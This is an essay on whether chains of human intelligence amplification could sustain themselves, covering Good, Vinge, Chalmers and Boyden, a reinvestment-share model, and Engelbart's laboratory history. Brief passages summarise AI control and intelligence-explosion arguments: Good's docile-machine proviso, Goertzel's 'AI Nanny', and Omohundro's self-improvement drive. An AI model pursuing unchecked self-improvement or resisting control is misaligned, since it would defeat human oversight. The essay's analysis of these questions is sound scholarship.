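# Recursive human intelligence amplification and what augmented people would do with it

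## What a chain of human intelligence amplification is

Intelligence amplification is any method that makes people better at solving problems where progress is limited by thinking. The method can be a tool, a drug, an implant or a genetic change, and the people it improves are called augmented. Since the 1950s, scientists and writers have wondered whether these improvements could form a chain, in which augmented people develop a stronger method and the people who receive it develop one that is stronger still. Whether this could happen depends partly on biology and engineering, and partly on what augmented people choose to do, since they might well prefer to use their new ability to make money instead of developing the next method.

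The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and supports it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (tsvibt, 2026) contrasts problems limited by thinking with those limited by physical strength, stamina or money. It counts memory, judgement, creativity and even political charisma as parts of intelligence, alongside the mathematics and engineering that IQ tests favour. In practice the target is IQ, because it is easy to measure, and "strong" amplification means something like 30 or 50 points, enough to take an average person to genius. The definition excludes kindness, determination and conscientiousness. These traits have a lot to do with what a person chooses to work on, so a method could fully meet this standard without changing its users' aims.

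The cyberneticist Ross Ashby gave the idea an early name in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He compared the modern thinker with a Roman engineer who needs more muscle. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real advance came when Watt drew on power outside the human body. A workman with a thousand horsepower commands about ten thousand times his own strength, and Ashby reckoned that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. He had machines in mind and thought the search for exceptional people was a dead end, but later writers also apply the term to people.

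### Stages and chains

A stage is one level of amplification together with the people who have it. A recursive chain is a series of stages in which the people of each stage help create the next. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a LessWrong forum post, imagines everyone at Neuralink, the brain-implant company, receiving an implant that makes them better at designing implants. These employees and their implant are the first stage. If they design a stronger implant, that implant and the people who receive it are the second stage, and so on.

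Some invented figures show where such a chain can stall. Suppose the company has 200 augmented engineers, each doing the work of two ordinary ones, and the next implant needs 2,000 ordinary engineer-years. If all of them work on it full time, it takes five years. But suppose half leave for better-paid work elsewhere and the rest give the new implant a fifth of their time. Then only a tenth of the stage's total effort goes into next-stage work, meaning work that brings the following stage nearer, whatever its motive. With this fraction, called the reinvestment share, at a tenth, the job takes fifty years, and the engineers will have retired by then. In general the wait is W/(rNp), where W is the work required, r the reinvestment share, N the number of people and p the output of each. The formula leaves out any help from unaugmented colleagues. A better implant raises p, but the chain speeds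 up only if r holds steady and the work required for the next implant grows by a smaller factor than p.

Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, also from 1956, that a designer can make something more capable than the designer, answering an old worry that this was impossible. He called anything that holds a system to a goal a regulator, and argued that the capacity of one regulator puts no upper limit on the capacity of another that it builds. In his example, twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They may fail if they work the controls by hand, yet succeed if they become mechanics and maintain air-conditioners. The extra capacity needs a source, as a crane driver's extra strength comes from coal. For a chain of augmented people, somebody would have to supply the laboratories, data, capital and labour that it comes from.

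### Good's argument, applied to people

The best-known version of the idea concerns machines. According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the statistician I. J. Good had described it by 1959 and named it six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

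The software engineer Ramez Naam has objected that the loop is nothing new. Engineers already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it, as Vinding reports him saying in *When Machines Improve Machines*. This is a fair reason to doubt that a loop must be explosive, and it also suggests that there are past chains to study.

Another gap in the argument is that Good's premises establish that the machine could design a successor, but not that it would spend its time doing so. That extra assumption is fairly natural for a machine built for the purpose, but much less natural for a person. *The biological intelligence explosion*, an online essay, applies Good's reasoning to genetics, with researchers who edit genes in their own brains, think better, and find the next set of edits. The essay concedes that people come with their own goals, that societies keep elaborate political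 systems because people cannot assume their neighbours share those goals, and that nobody has a human being's source code to adjust beforehand.

People also cannot be copied. According to tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a brain emulation (a scanned brain running as software) can run faster, split into several processes, and exist in two versions for comparison. A living engineer can do none of these things, and each new engineer has to be educated separately and has to want the job.

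A commenter on *The biological intelligence explosion* points out that a modified embryo also needs about twenty years to grow up before it can contribute to making better embryos. Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, which expects embryo editing for intelligence to begin by 2050, concedes that tinkering with a machine looks easier than modifying a species "one generation at a time". The delay also changes who benefits. An engineer with an implant gains from her own work, whereas a geneticist who improves embryos passes the gain to children, who may not want to work in genetics two decades later.

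### Vinge's human path

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He used "intelligence amplification" mainly for the networks and interfaces. He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and building on a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He added that it was already happening, mostly without its developers recognising it as intelligence amplification. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation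 could get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* proposes, in its later part, projects ranging from office software to brain implants. The software would include programs that make a team more effective than its members. The paper also suggests admitting teams of a human and a computer to chess tournaments, and developing interfaces that don't require the user to sit in front of a machine. A link of 100 bits per second into the brain would already help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second but would require extremely precise electrodes. Because adding a fast connection to a fully developed brain seemed nearly intractable, the paper suggests having the electrodes in place while the brain forms, starting with animal embryos.

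Vinge did not expect prohibition to stop any of this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a great competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first. That argument is persuasive for a better computer, which repays its buyer within a year or two, but weaker for an edited embryo, which gives nobody an edge for twenty years. He had also hoped the human path would prove safer, but ended up doubtful, partly because a reviewer warned him of "a rather sinister elite". His ranking of human amplification against AI is open to dispute too. One commenter on tsvibt's 2026 essay thinks it quite likely that superhuman AI will arrive well before strong amplification, though tsvibt sees a substantial chance that there is time for the genetic route.

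### Tools, drugs, implants and genes

The methods fall into four families. For most of them, the available figures are estimates by one enthusiast, tsvibt, who says the numbers in the overview's summary table are made up. tsvibt also sets an extreme standard, which is to produce people seven standard deviations (about 105 IQ points) above the mean, so a method tsvibt dismisses may still be useful.

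Tools such as writing, search engines and AI assistants move part of the work outside the brain without changing the brain itself. How much they help depends heavily on the task. A calculator makes anyone superhuman at long division, but tsvibt expects software to help little with the deepest philosophical problems. Adults can adopt a tool right away, so a stage lasts only as long as it takes to build the tool and learn to use it, which may be months.

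Drugs alter the chemistry of an existing brain for some hours. tsvibt dismisses them as "weaksauce" without giving a figure. A dose works the same day, but the slow part of a stage is finding and testing a better compound, which takes years.

Implants connect electrodes to neurons to link brain tissue with a computer or with other brain tissue. Current devices provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and tsvibt guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. A stage would require a generation of hardware and an operation on every recipient, so it would also take years.

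Genetic methods could produce the largest gains but would take the longest. By tsvibt's calculation, a child grown from a cell with many favourable genetic variants would gain about 50 IQ points, but the techniques still lack a crucial step. The optimistic ceiling for editing adults' brain cells is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. The embryo technique could plausibly be ready in five or ten years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding, tsvibt thinks, but the children would then have to grow up.

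If these guesses are even roughly right, the stages that bring larger gains also take longer. A chain of tools could go through a dozen stages, each with a small gain, in the time one genetic stage takes. A genetic chain would also depend on people not yet born continuing to pursue its purpose.

### Could they, would they, and who would let them

People often conflate three questions: whether augmented people could build the next stage, whether they would want to, and whether others would let them or pay them to. *The biological intelligence explosion* spends nearly all its length on the first and gives the third one line, which says that the whole thing may be taboo. *Biointelligence Explosion* describes biohackers rewriting their own genes to suit their "wishes and dreams" in a "positive feedback loop of cognitive enhancement", which assumes that they would all want more cognition. The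 Neuralink example assumes that the engineers stay and that the company keeps paying them.

The three questions call for different evidence. Physiology bears on the first. *The biological intelligence explosion*, tsvibt's 2026 essay, suggests that a brain could use ten times its present energy. A commenter replied that this would take about twice the blood flow that the whole body ordinarily gets, and tsvibt granted that this was probably a problem. The second question requires looking at what able people do when they have a real choice. Another commenter on the essay observes that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI, which the commenter considers urgent. High ability plainly does not by itself lead people to choose that cause, whatever its merits. The third question is about budgets, employers and laws.

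The chain stops if people cannot build the next stage, do not want to, or lack the money or permission. From a distance these cases look the same, because no next stage appears in any of them. An implant engineer who leaves for a bank may have run out of ideas, lost interest or lost her funding. Only lost interest counts as disinclination, which means that people could build the next stage but do not want to. Her departure is poor evidence of disinclination unless somebody had offered her the money and permission to continue.

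### What people can do with a gain

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, sorts the things empowered people do into meeting their own needs, helping their families and societies, inventing new ways to empower one another, and doing harm, with leaded petrol as an example of the last. For following a chain, a finer list is more useful: next-stage work, wealth, weapons, power, status, leisure, and other people's problems, such as disease.

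The entries overlap. Vinge recommended limb prosthetics partly because they had a direct commercial use, and he also saw them as a step towards links between brains and computers. A firm making them would earn money, help its patients and do next-stage work at the same time. Even his mixed chess teams, which were a pastime for the players, had the purpose of advancing research. A next stage that people reach while pursuing another end is a by-product, and a chain made entirely of by-products would not require anyone to care about intelligence amplification. An activity's motive and effect therefore need separate entries, and the shares of effort going to the different uses can add up to more than 100%.

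Work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, belongs to the human chain only to the extent that the result makes people better at solving problems. An augmented researcher might instead decide, as the commenter who raised the twenty-year delay predicts, that building an AI from scratch is easier than enhancing human biology further. The improvement might then continue at computer speed in machines rather than in people.

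Four questions let us compare cases. Who had the new capability? This is often a much smaller group than the people who later benefited. What did they use it for, judging by how they spent their time as well as what they announced? Who paid, and what did the payer expect in return? Did a next stage follow? The answer is yes only if people who had the earlier method used it to help make the later one, because better methods follow earlier ones anyway.

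## Why augmented people might or might not build the next stage

Good infers what a more intelligent designer would build from what it could build. The philosopher David Chalmers made that step explicit in *The Singularity* (2010), where he restated the argument as a list of premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He attached a condition to each premise to cover designers who could build a successor but don't. He wrote mainly about machines, but much of his reasoning also applies to augmented people.

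### The premises

Chalmers writes "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He then argues:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

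"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", and a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings.

He offers two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. A chain of human amplification can skip this premise, because human-level intelligence already exists.

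Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Most computer programs qualify. Biological reproduction does not obviously qualify, since he notes that getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent babies, though genetic engineering might change that. He also describes a route to AI+ that starts with enhancing human brains through genes, drugs, surgery, education, implants or better surroundings. The enhanced people might then find further methods that nobody can find today. But he suspects that brain enhancement would be "at best a first stage", because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits. That is a guess about how far human enhancement can go, and several rounds of it might be possible before it reaches the limit.

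Premise 3 is recursive. Let δ be the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to its creator's. If every system in the series can create another at least δ times as intelligent, the series eventually reaches any level of intelligence. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps. Software might get through these steps quickly, but 49 human generations of twenty years each would take nearly a thousand years.

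This reasoning assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems (the proportionality thesis). Chalmers concedes that returns may diminish instead, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, however many stages people were willing to build. His evidence for proportionality is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

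The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), finds the Turing example much too thin as evidence. Turing is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates design ability with intelligence, although Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing such machines. This second objection is more damaging for human amplification, because a method that raised IQ by 30 points might produce thousands of cleverer people but very few better neuroscientists.

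Chalmers's 2012 response to his critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, includes a parody that applies the argument to people. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested replacing the machines in the argument with teachers. A "superteacher" could surpass every existing teacher at teaching, including the teaching of teachers, and this would lead to a teaching explosion. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. Motive is a further reason to doubt a teaching explosion, because most of a fine teacher's pupils become accountants, nurses or engineers and never train a teacher.

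### Disinclination and active prevention

Chalmers distinguishes structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle limits the self-improving ability itself, such as through diminishing returns. A correlation obstacle arises if that ability grows without improving anything else people care about. A manifestation obstacle arises if the ability exists but nobody uses it. He thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious, and that the most likely ones are motivational.

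He argues in a footnote that people will use an ability if they have enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters are therefore either situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy, or motivational, meaning disinclination or active prevention. He admits that unfavourable circumstances are not always clearly distinct from a missing ability, and gives lack of resources as a borderline case, so an engineer with no laboratory might count as either.

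He suggests that disinclination could arise in two ways. A designer might give AI+ systems an aversion to creating successors, or the systems might be intelligent enough to see that successors are against their interests. Nobody can set an augmented adult's aversions beforehand, but augmented people could still be disinclined out of self-interest. A lawyer with the only implant in town, for example, might not want a better one developed, because a rival could buy it and gain a larger advantage.

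Chalmers gives several reasons why all this may fail to stop the process. Governments could use law, money or force to prevent the work, but it isn't obvious that they could do so indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. A proponent can add that the explosion needs only one AI+ that greatly values creating a better one. Chalmers accepts this if that system is the first AI+, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to control it.

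Chalmers also doubted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a system slightly more intelligent than humans that would block further attempts to build such systems until people understood the risks. A single breakaway project could defeat the plan, and Chalmers thought a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so a more capable system would probably exist elsewhere by the time the nanny was ready.

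These replies are weaker when the builders are people. A single machine that pursued the next stage might copy itself and work day and night, but a geneticist would need colleagues, a building, volunteers and funding. Fear of a foreign rival is also less pressing when the rival's edited embryos still have to grow up. Still, a human chain doesn't need everyone's agreement either. A few hundred willing people with money could continue it while everyone else ignored them or disapproved.

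The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". If it were right, Prinz argued, a singularity would probably have happened already. As Chalmers reports Prinz's reasoning, superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, we would probably be living in one of them, and our creators would probably destroy us before we became a threat. Prinz added that we might well destroy ourselves first by ordinary means, such as disease, weapons or environmental ruin.

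Chalmers replied that superintelligent scientists would probably leave millions of simulations running unwatched, much as scientists do now, and could contain them without destroying them. He conceded that ordinary catastrophes might or might not prevent superintelligence, but he was content with the conclusion that it will come if nothing defeats it. That is a fair defence of a conditional claim, but a forecast also depends on how likely the defeaters are. Prinz's examples are all disasters, so they don't address whether people who were safe, funded and able would bother to build the next stage.

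### A loop that settles

In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), the neuroengineer Ed Boyden argued that a feedback loop of intelligence amplification might quickly stop unless motivation grew too. Getting anything done requires pursuing a goal doggedly, sometimes to a delusional degree that goes against intelligence. A very advanced mind might see no point in designing a successor, since even the sun will eventually die, and play video games instead. So anyone who builds an intelligent machine to build others would also need what Boyden calls "motivation amplification", a drive that each generation passes on to the next.

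He also worries that a more intelligent being will imagine many more possibilities than it can carry out, and that the extra ones may distract it from its original goal or be too many to evaluate. Augmented people would face this problem in ordinary decisions such as choosing a job. An engineer whose ability has doubled will get more job offers, and designing the next implant is only one of them.

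Boyden considers it a worse problem that substitutes can take over a motive. Addictive drugs imitate the satisfaction a drive aims at, and he puts e-mail and other kinds of information in the same category. People may become absorbed in the ever more engaging technologies they invent. He calls the result a "societal fixed point", a state that keeps reproducing itself, such as a population plugged into the internet watching videos forever.

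In mathematics, a fixed point of a rule is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Suppose ordinary people score 100 on some scale of ability, and each later stage scores half the previous stage's score plus 60. The scores then run 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on towards 120, which is a fixed point because half of 120 plus 60 is 120. A population that started at 140 would fall to 130, then 125, and also approach 120. If each stage instead scored 10% more than the last, the scores would run 110, 121, 133.1 and keep rising without limit.

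A population near a fixed point does not always move towards it. If each stage scored twice its predecessor's score minus 100, then 100 would be a fixed point, but a population at 101 would move away from it, to 102, 104 and then 108. Boyden says only that nearby values will "often" move towards a fixed point, and he offers no measurement that would show which kind of rule describes people. He cites the tens of millions of Americans with substance addictions as evidence that distraction is common, but he has no evidence that it increases with intelligence. His fixed point also requires nearly everybody to be distracted. If 99% of augmented people watched videos all day, the remaining 1% could still be enough to staff a research institute.

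I think the strongest part of the essay is Boyden's remark that passing on motivation to the next generation is one of the hardest arts.

Chalmers expects machines that value scientific progress to create successors that value it too, because a designer can choose what a machine values. A chain of people also depends on each stage passing that value on to the next, but parents and professors can do this only through persuasion and example.

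### Wanting the next stage and building it

The argument on the other side is that thinking better makes almost any aim easier to reach. This gives people an instrumental reason to want more intelligence, meaning that they want it because it helps them get something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking machines will have a drive to improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract it. In *The superintelligent will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended the more general claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

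In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares an agent that wants a galaxy full of flourishing people with one that wants to fill space with giant cheesecakes. Both need matter and energy, and both would do better if they were smarter. On this view, augmented people could care only about money or curing cancer and still want the next stage of amplification.

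A draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, disputes the general claim. It imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires we know almost nothing about, and concludes that if those desires are random, we should give no better than even odds that she would choose to enhance her own cognition. The paper does find that rationality biases her choices in some respects. This is a useful warning about unfamiliar minds, but human desires are far from random. Most people want health, security, money and the respect of others, and greater ability usually helps with all of these.

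The harder problem in the human case is that people may want the next stage without wanting to build it themselves. Suppose a researcher with forty working years left could build a tool that doubles her output. If building it takes five years, her remaining thirty-five produce as much as seventy ordinary years, compared with the forty she would otherwise have. If it takes twenty, she only breaks even. But if a colleague builds the tool in five years and lets her use it, she has five ordinary years and thirty-five doubled ones, equal to seventy-five ordinary years. Her best plan is to let him build it, and he may be thinking the same about her.

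The instrumental argument works best for a quick tool that its builder will use, such as a programmer's own software. It weakens when the gain goes to someone else's child, as when a geneticist improves embryos, and it can become a reason not to build when the gain goes to a rival. A self-improving machine avoids most of this because it is both the builder and the beneficiary.

Payment can give people a reason to improve a method that won't make them more intelligent themselves. Parents have reasons to want an able child, and a clinic that sells embryo selection collects its fee without waiting to see how the child turns out. Its staff therefore have a strong incentive to improve the method, and better methods may appear quickly. But the clinic's progress isn't recursive until some of the children join the work, which they may not do.

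### A model with invented figures

A small model shows how much depends on motive. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and it uses the formula from the implant company with new letters:

T = D / (s × N × p)

T is the time to the next stage in years, D is the work needed in ordinary person-years, s is the reinvestment share, N is the number of augmented people, and p is each augmented person's output relative to an ordinary worker's.

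Suppose the next stage takes 2,000 ordinary person-years of work (D), and there are 10,000 augmented people (N), each 1.5 times as productive as an ordinary person (p). If the share of their working time spent on the next stage (s) is 1%, the equivalent of 100 people work on it full time. They produce 150 ordinary person-years of work a year, so the job takes 13.3 years. If another 900 people switch to this work, s rises to 10% and the job takes 1.33 years. Raising p tenfold would shorten the wait by the same amount, but would require an extraordinary breakthrough.

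Now suppose that the following stage is twice as hard, so that D is 4,000, while the better method has raised p to 2.25.

| Case | D | s | N | p | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wait, low share | 2,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| First wait, high share | 2,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Second wait, low share | 4,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 2.25 | 17.8 |
| Second wait, high share | 4,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
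| Second wait, after wide sales | 4,000 | 0.19% | 100,000 | 2.25 | 9.4 |

At a share of 1%, the second wait is 17.8 years, a third longer than the first, even though everyone has become more productive. At 10%, the second wait is also a third longer. A higher share shortens every wait, but a constant share, however high, does not by itself make each wait shorter than the last. For that, s × N × p has to grow by a larger factor than D. Here D doubles and p grows by half, so the waits get longer unless s or N grows enough to compensate.

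The last row shows how a firm could speed up the next stage even if it wanted only revenue. Suppose it sells the method to another 90,000 people, who care much less about the next stage and give it only 0.1% of their effort. The average share falls from 1% to 0.19%, but the newcomers add the equivalent of ninety full-time workers to the original hundred, so the wait falls from 17.8 years to 9.4. A falling reinvestment share is therefore poor evidence that a chain is slowing, unless we also know how many people have joined.

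The formula leaves out many things, two of which could change the answer completely. One is the work of unaugmented researchers. If 500 of them had been working full time on the first next stage, it would have taken 3.1 years even with the augmented share at 1%, and augmented people would have done less than a quarter of the work. The motives of augmented people would then matter much less, but with so much of the work done by others, it would be a stretch to call the process recursive.

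The model also omits delays that extra effort cannot shorten, such as a clinical trial or a childhood. Adding twenty years for children to grow up makes the first wait 33.3 years at a share of 1% and 21.3 years at 10%, so a tenfold larger share shortens the wait by only about a third. The model also treats person-years as interchangeable and assumes that money and equipment are always available and that some finite amount of work will produce the next stage.

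### How the returns might change

Yudkowsky asks how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning the further gains a mind gets by spending its earlier gains on improving minds. He uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because some of the neutrons arrived late. If k had reached that figure without the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warns against treating minds as uranium, but the effect of delay is relevant to a genetic chain, in which every new contributor arrives late.

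He describes three possibilities for intelligence. If k is well below 1, improvement fizzles, and attempts to raise human intelligence with genes, drugs or implants fail because most of it turns out to be impossible to reproduce or not worth the cost. If k is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy. If k is far above 1, there is an explosion. He argues for the explosive case on the grounds that people have gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers but could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could. Biological amplification would give people some of that ability, but it would work much more slowly.

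Yudkowsky sets motive aside and asks how fast an agent could improve if it tried as hard as possible, since there is little point in restraining one that would be slow anyway. In the model, this means setting s to 100%, which cuts the first wait to about seven weeks. That is a sensible upper limit on speed for a machine built to improve itself, but a poor guide to ten thousand people with other obligations. The difference between seven weeks and 13.3 years comes entirely from what they choose to work on.

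Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are used up. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Research on computer chips has also yielded less for the same effort. Stricter rules on trials may account for some of the decline in drug approvals per dollar, but they would hardly explain the slower growth in crop yields.

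Thorstad argues that as the easy discoveries run out, the remaining problems are harder in themselves, so augmented scientists would face the difficulty too. He adds that one slow step can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only about ten times faster. For embryo selection, the slow step might well be waiting for the children to grow up.

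Thorstad, however, is arguing against a sustained acceleration that carries machines many orders of magnitude beyond us. He allows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what we know. A human chain of two or three stages might be that modest, and his objection would then be a prediction about how fast the chain advances. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, which Thorstad criticises, calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the design effort applied to a system by the system's resistance to improvement. The model has the same form, with s × N × p as the effort and D as the resistance, and Thorstad's evidence suggests that D will keep rising.

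Harder problems and weaker motives would also compound each other. If D doubles and p rises to 2.25 as before, but half the people working on the next stage leave for other jobs, the second wait is 35.6 years, long enough that most of those who began the work would retire before it was finished.

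## Engelbart's laboratory and its plan to improve its own tools

Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer in California, tried to start a recursive chain. From 1963 he ran a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), later named the Augmentation Research Center, where the staff built computer tools and then used them to build better ones. Nearly all their effort was supposed to go into next-stage work, so the reinvestment share would be high, and the builders would be the first to benefit from what they built. But the laboratory lost most of its funding for this work after about eleven years, and its best-known inventions reached the public through other organisations.

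In a history of his own work, Engelbart (1986) recalls deciding in 1951 that humanity's problems were becoming more complex and urgent faster than people were learning to cope with them. He had serviced radar screens in the Navy, and he pictured people at similar screens, thinking through problems together on a shared computer. He was not trying to get rich, and he knew that a crusade like this would have no normal source of government or business revenue.

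### The 1962 plan

Engelbart joined SRI in 1957. Two years later a small Air Force grant gave him time to work out his ideas, which he published as a report in 1962. He used "augmenting human intellect" to mean helping people understand complicated situations faster and better, and solve problems that had seemed insoluble. According to Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002), he believed that tools shape how people think, so people's methods and language would have to develop together with the machines.

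In a passage headed "Whom to augment first", the report recommends starting with computer programmers. A programmer can work alone on realistic problems without much reference material, which makes experiments simpler. Programs have an unambiguous form that a computer can process, and testing whether they work is fairly easy. Programmers were already used to computers, so the new techniques would seem less strange to them than to most people. The research itself also required a lot of programming, so any gain in programming would speed up the research, and this reason shaped the whole plan.

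Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature". His researchers would be developing ways to make people better at complex intellectual problems. Their own work was such a problem, so they were among the people they were trying to help. He proposed leaving four to six people free to work on becoming better at whatever programming their research required. They would begin with simple tools for writing and rearranging text and symbols, and use each improvement immediately, even if it was rough.

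Engelbart had previously favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he thought that a group making real progress would notice it without sophisticated measurement, and that a more scientific approach would be needed only if no gain was obvious after a year or so. This saved time, but it meant that later critics had no figure for the productivity gain they were arguing about.

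Once the idea was shown to work, one group would keep making tools for the researchers while another turned the results into practical systems for outsiders. The report warns that, by then, getting people to apply the new techniques to society's most critical problems "might in fact be the most critical problem of all".

### Building the system and working in it

In late 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of a new computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He wanted people and computers to work closely together, and he promoted time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once. He funded Engelbart in 1963. Engelbart had wanted his own computer, but Licklider asked him to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica, more than 300 miles away. The first year produced little. Engelbart credits an unexpected offer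 of NASA money from Robert Taylor, another psychologist, with saving the programme. An Air Force centre in Rome, New York, later added funds and managed the contracts. Bardini and Friedewald point out that the bootstrapping approach suited these sponsors because it gave Engelbart quick results to show them.

By the end of 1968 the group had twelve screens running from one computer, ten of them in staff offices. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a system in which each user had a keyboard, a mouse and a five-key pad for the other hand. Bill English had built the mouse from Engelbart's sketches, and it beat the light pen and the joystick in the group's tests of speed and accuracy. Users needed about five hours of practice before the pad became worthwhile. The software, called NLS (oN-Line System), stored text as a numbered outline with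 links between passages. Users could display only the main headings, the first line of each entry or the passages containing a particular phrase, and skilled users changed the view several times within seconds.

The staff used NLS to write and debug NLS's own programs, and kept their designs, plans, reports and notes in it. Engelbart and English call the assignment "recursive" because the group was developing tools to make itself better at developing tools. They report that people usually disliked the outlined text at first but later came to prefer it, though their evidence is the group's own experience. From about 1970 the staff also used the Journal, a permanent archive of their memos and messages, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years.

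The loop worked on a small scale. The 1968 system took five years to develop on four successive computers, and the people who used each version helped build the next. But the computers themselves came from outside manufacturers.

Engelbart demonstrated NLS to more than a thousand people at a San Francisco conference on 9 December 1968. Charles Irby, who was in the audience, recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction* that he found Bill English afterwards and offered to help. He later joined the laboratory.

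### How the laboratory lost its people and money

The laboratory had about 30 staff in 1969, according to Bardini and Friedewald. NLS already served a single user well, but one of Engelbart's students complained that it did little to help people work together. ARPA was then building the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, so that its research centres could share programs, data and machines. Engelbart remembers wondering at first why anyone would want such a network, but he soon realised that it could give NLS a community of users. In April 1967 he volunteered to run the ARPANET's Network Information Center. His staff were displeased when he told them.

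The network's users had different ideas about the centre. Some saw little need for it, while others wanted it to lead in setting the network's conventions. Users mostly treated it as a library that would collect and distribute documents, and showed little interest in adopting NLS. The disagreement became a crisis when the centre went online in late 1971. Simpler electronic mail programs were also available, and NLS mail was never widely used outside the laboratory.

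By then, veterans central to building NLS, including English and the programmer Jeff Rulifson, had left for the new Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 and 1971.

In January 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into four groups, called PODs, and made them meet for at least two hours a week. He mixed the groups by age, sex, training and role, and wanted them to discuss the staff's personal development and how the laboratory was run. People talked about raising children and their philosophies of life, but also complained about vague roles and Engelbart springing new ideas on them. Several felt the laboratory was becoming a service operation and doing less research. In September 1972 a consultant's report found a clash of personal values and a working culture dominated by relations with the leader.

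Engelbart also offered to pay half the fee for staff to attend Erhard Seminars Training, a commercial self-help course. Bardini and Friedewald report that some people gave up research and moved to communes. For this episode they rely heavily on a fictionalised account by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée, although he and other former staff confirmed parts of it in interviews. The damage from the course is therefore less certain than the complaints about management, which are preserved in the Journal.

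Two memos from October 1973 describe the conflict with the network's users. Richard Watson, a manager at the laboratory, wrote that the information centre often had lower priority than broader aims, and that the staff had sometimes misjudged users' needs by thinking of them in terms of NLS. He also complained that ARPA had given little or no guidance about what it wanted. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the centre, replied that colleagues treated her staff as a nuisance, even though organising and retrieving information was worthwhile research in itself.

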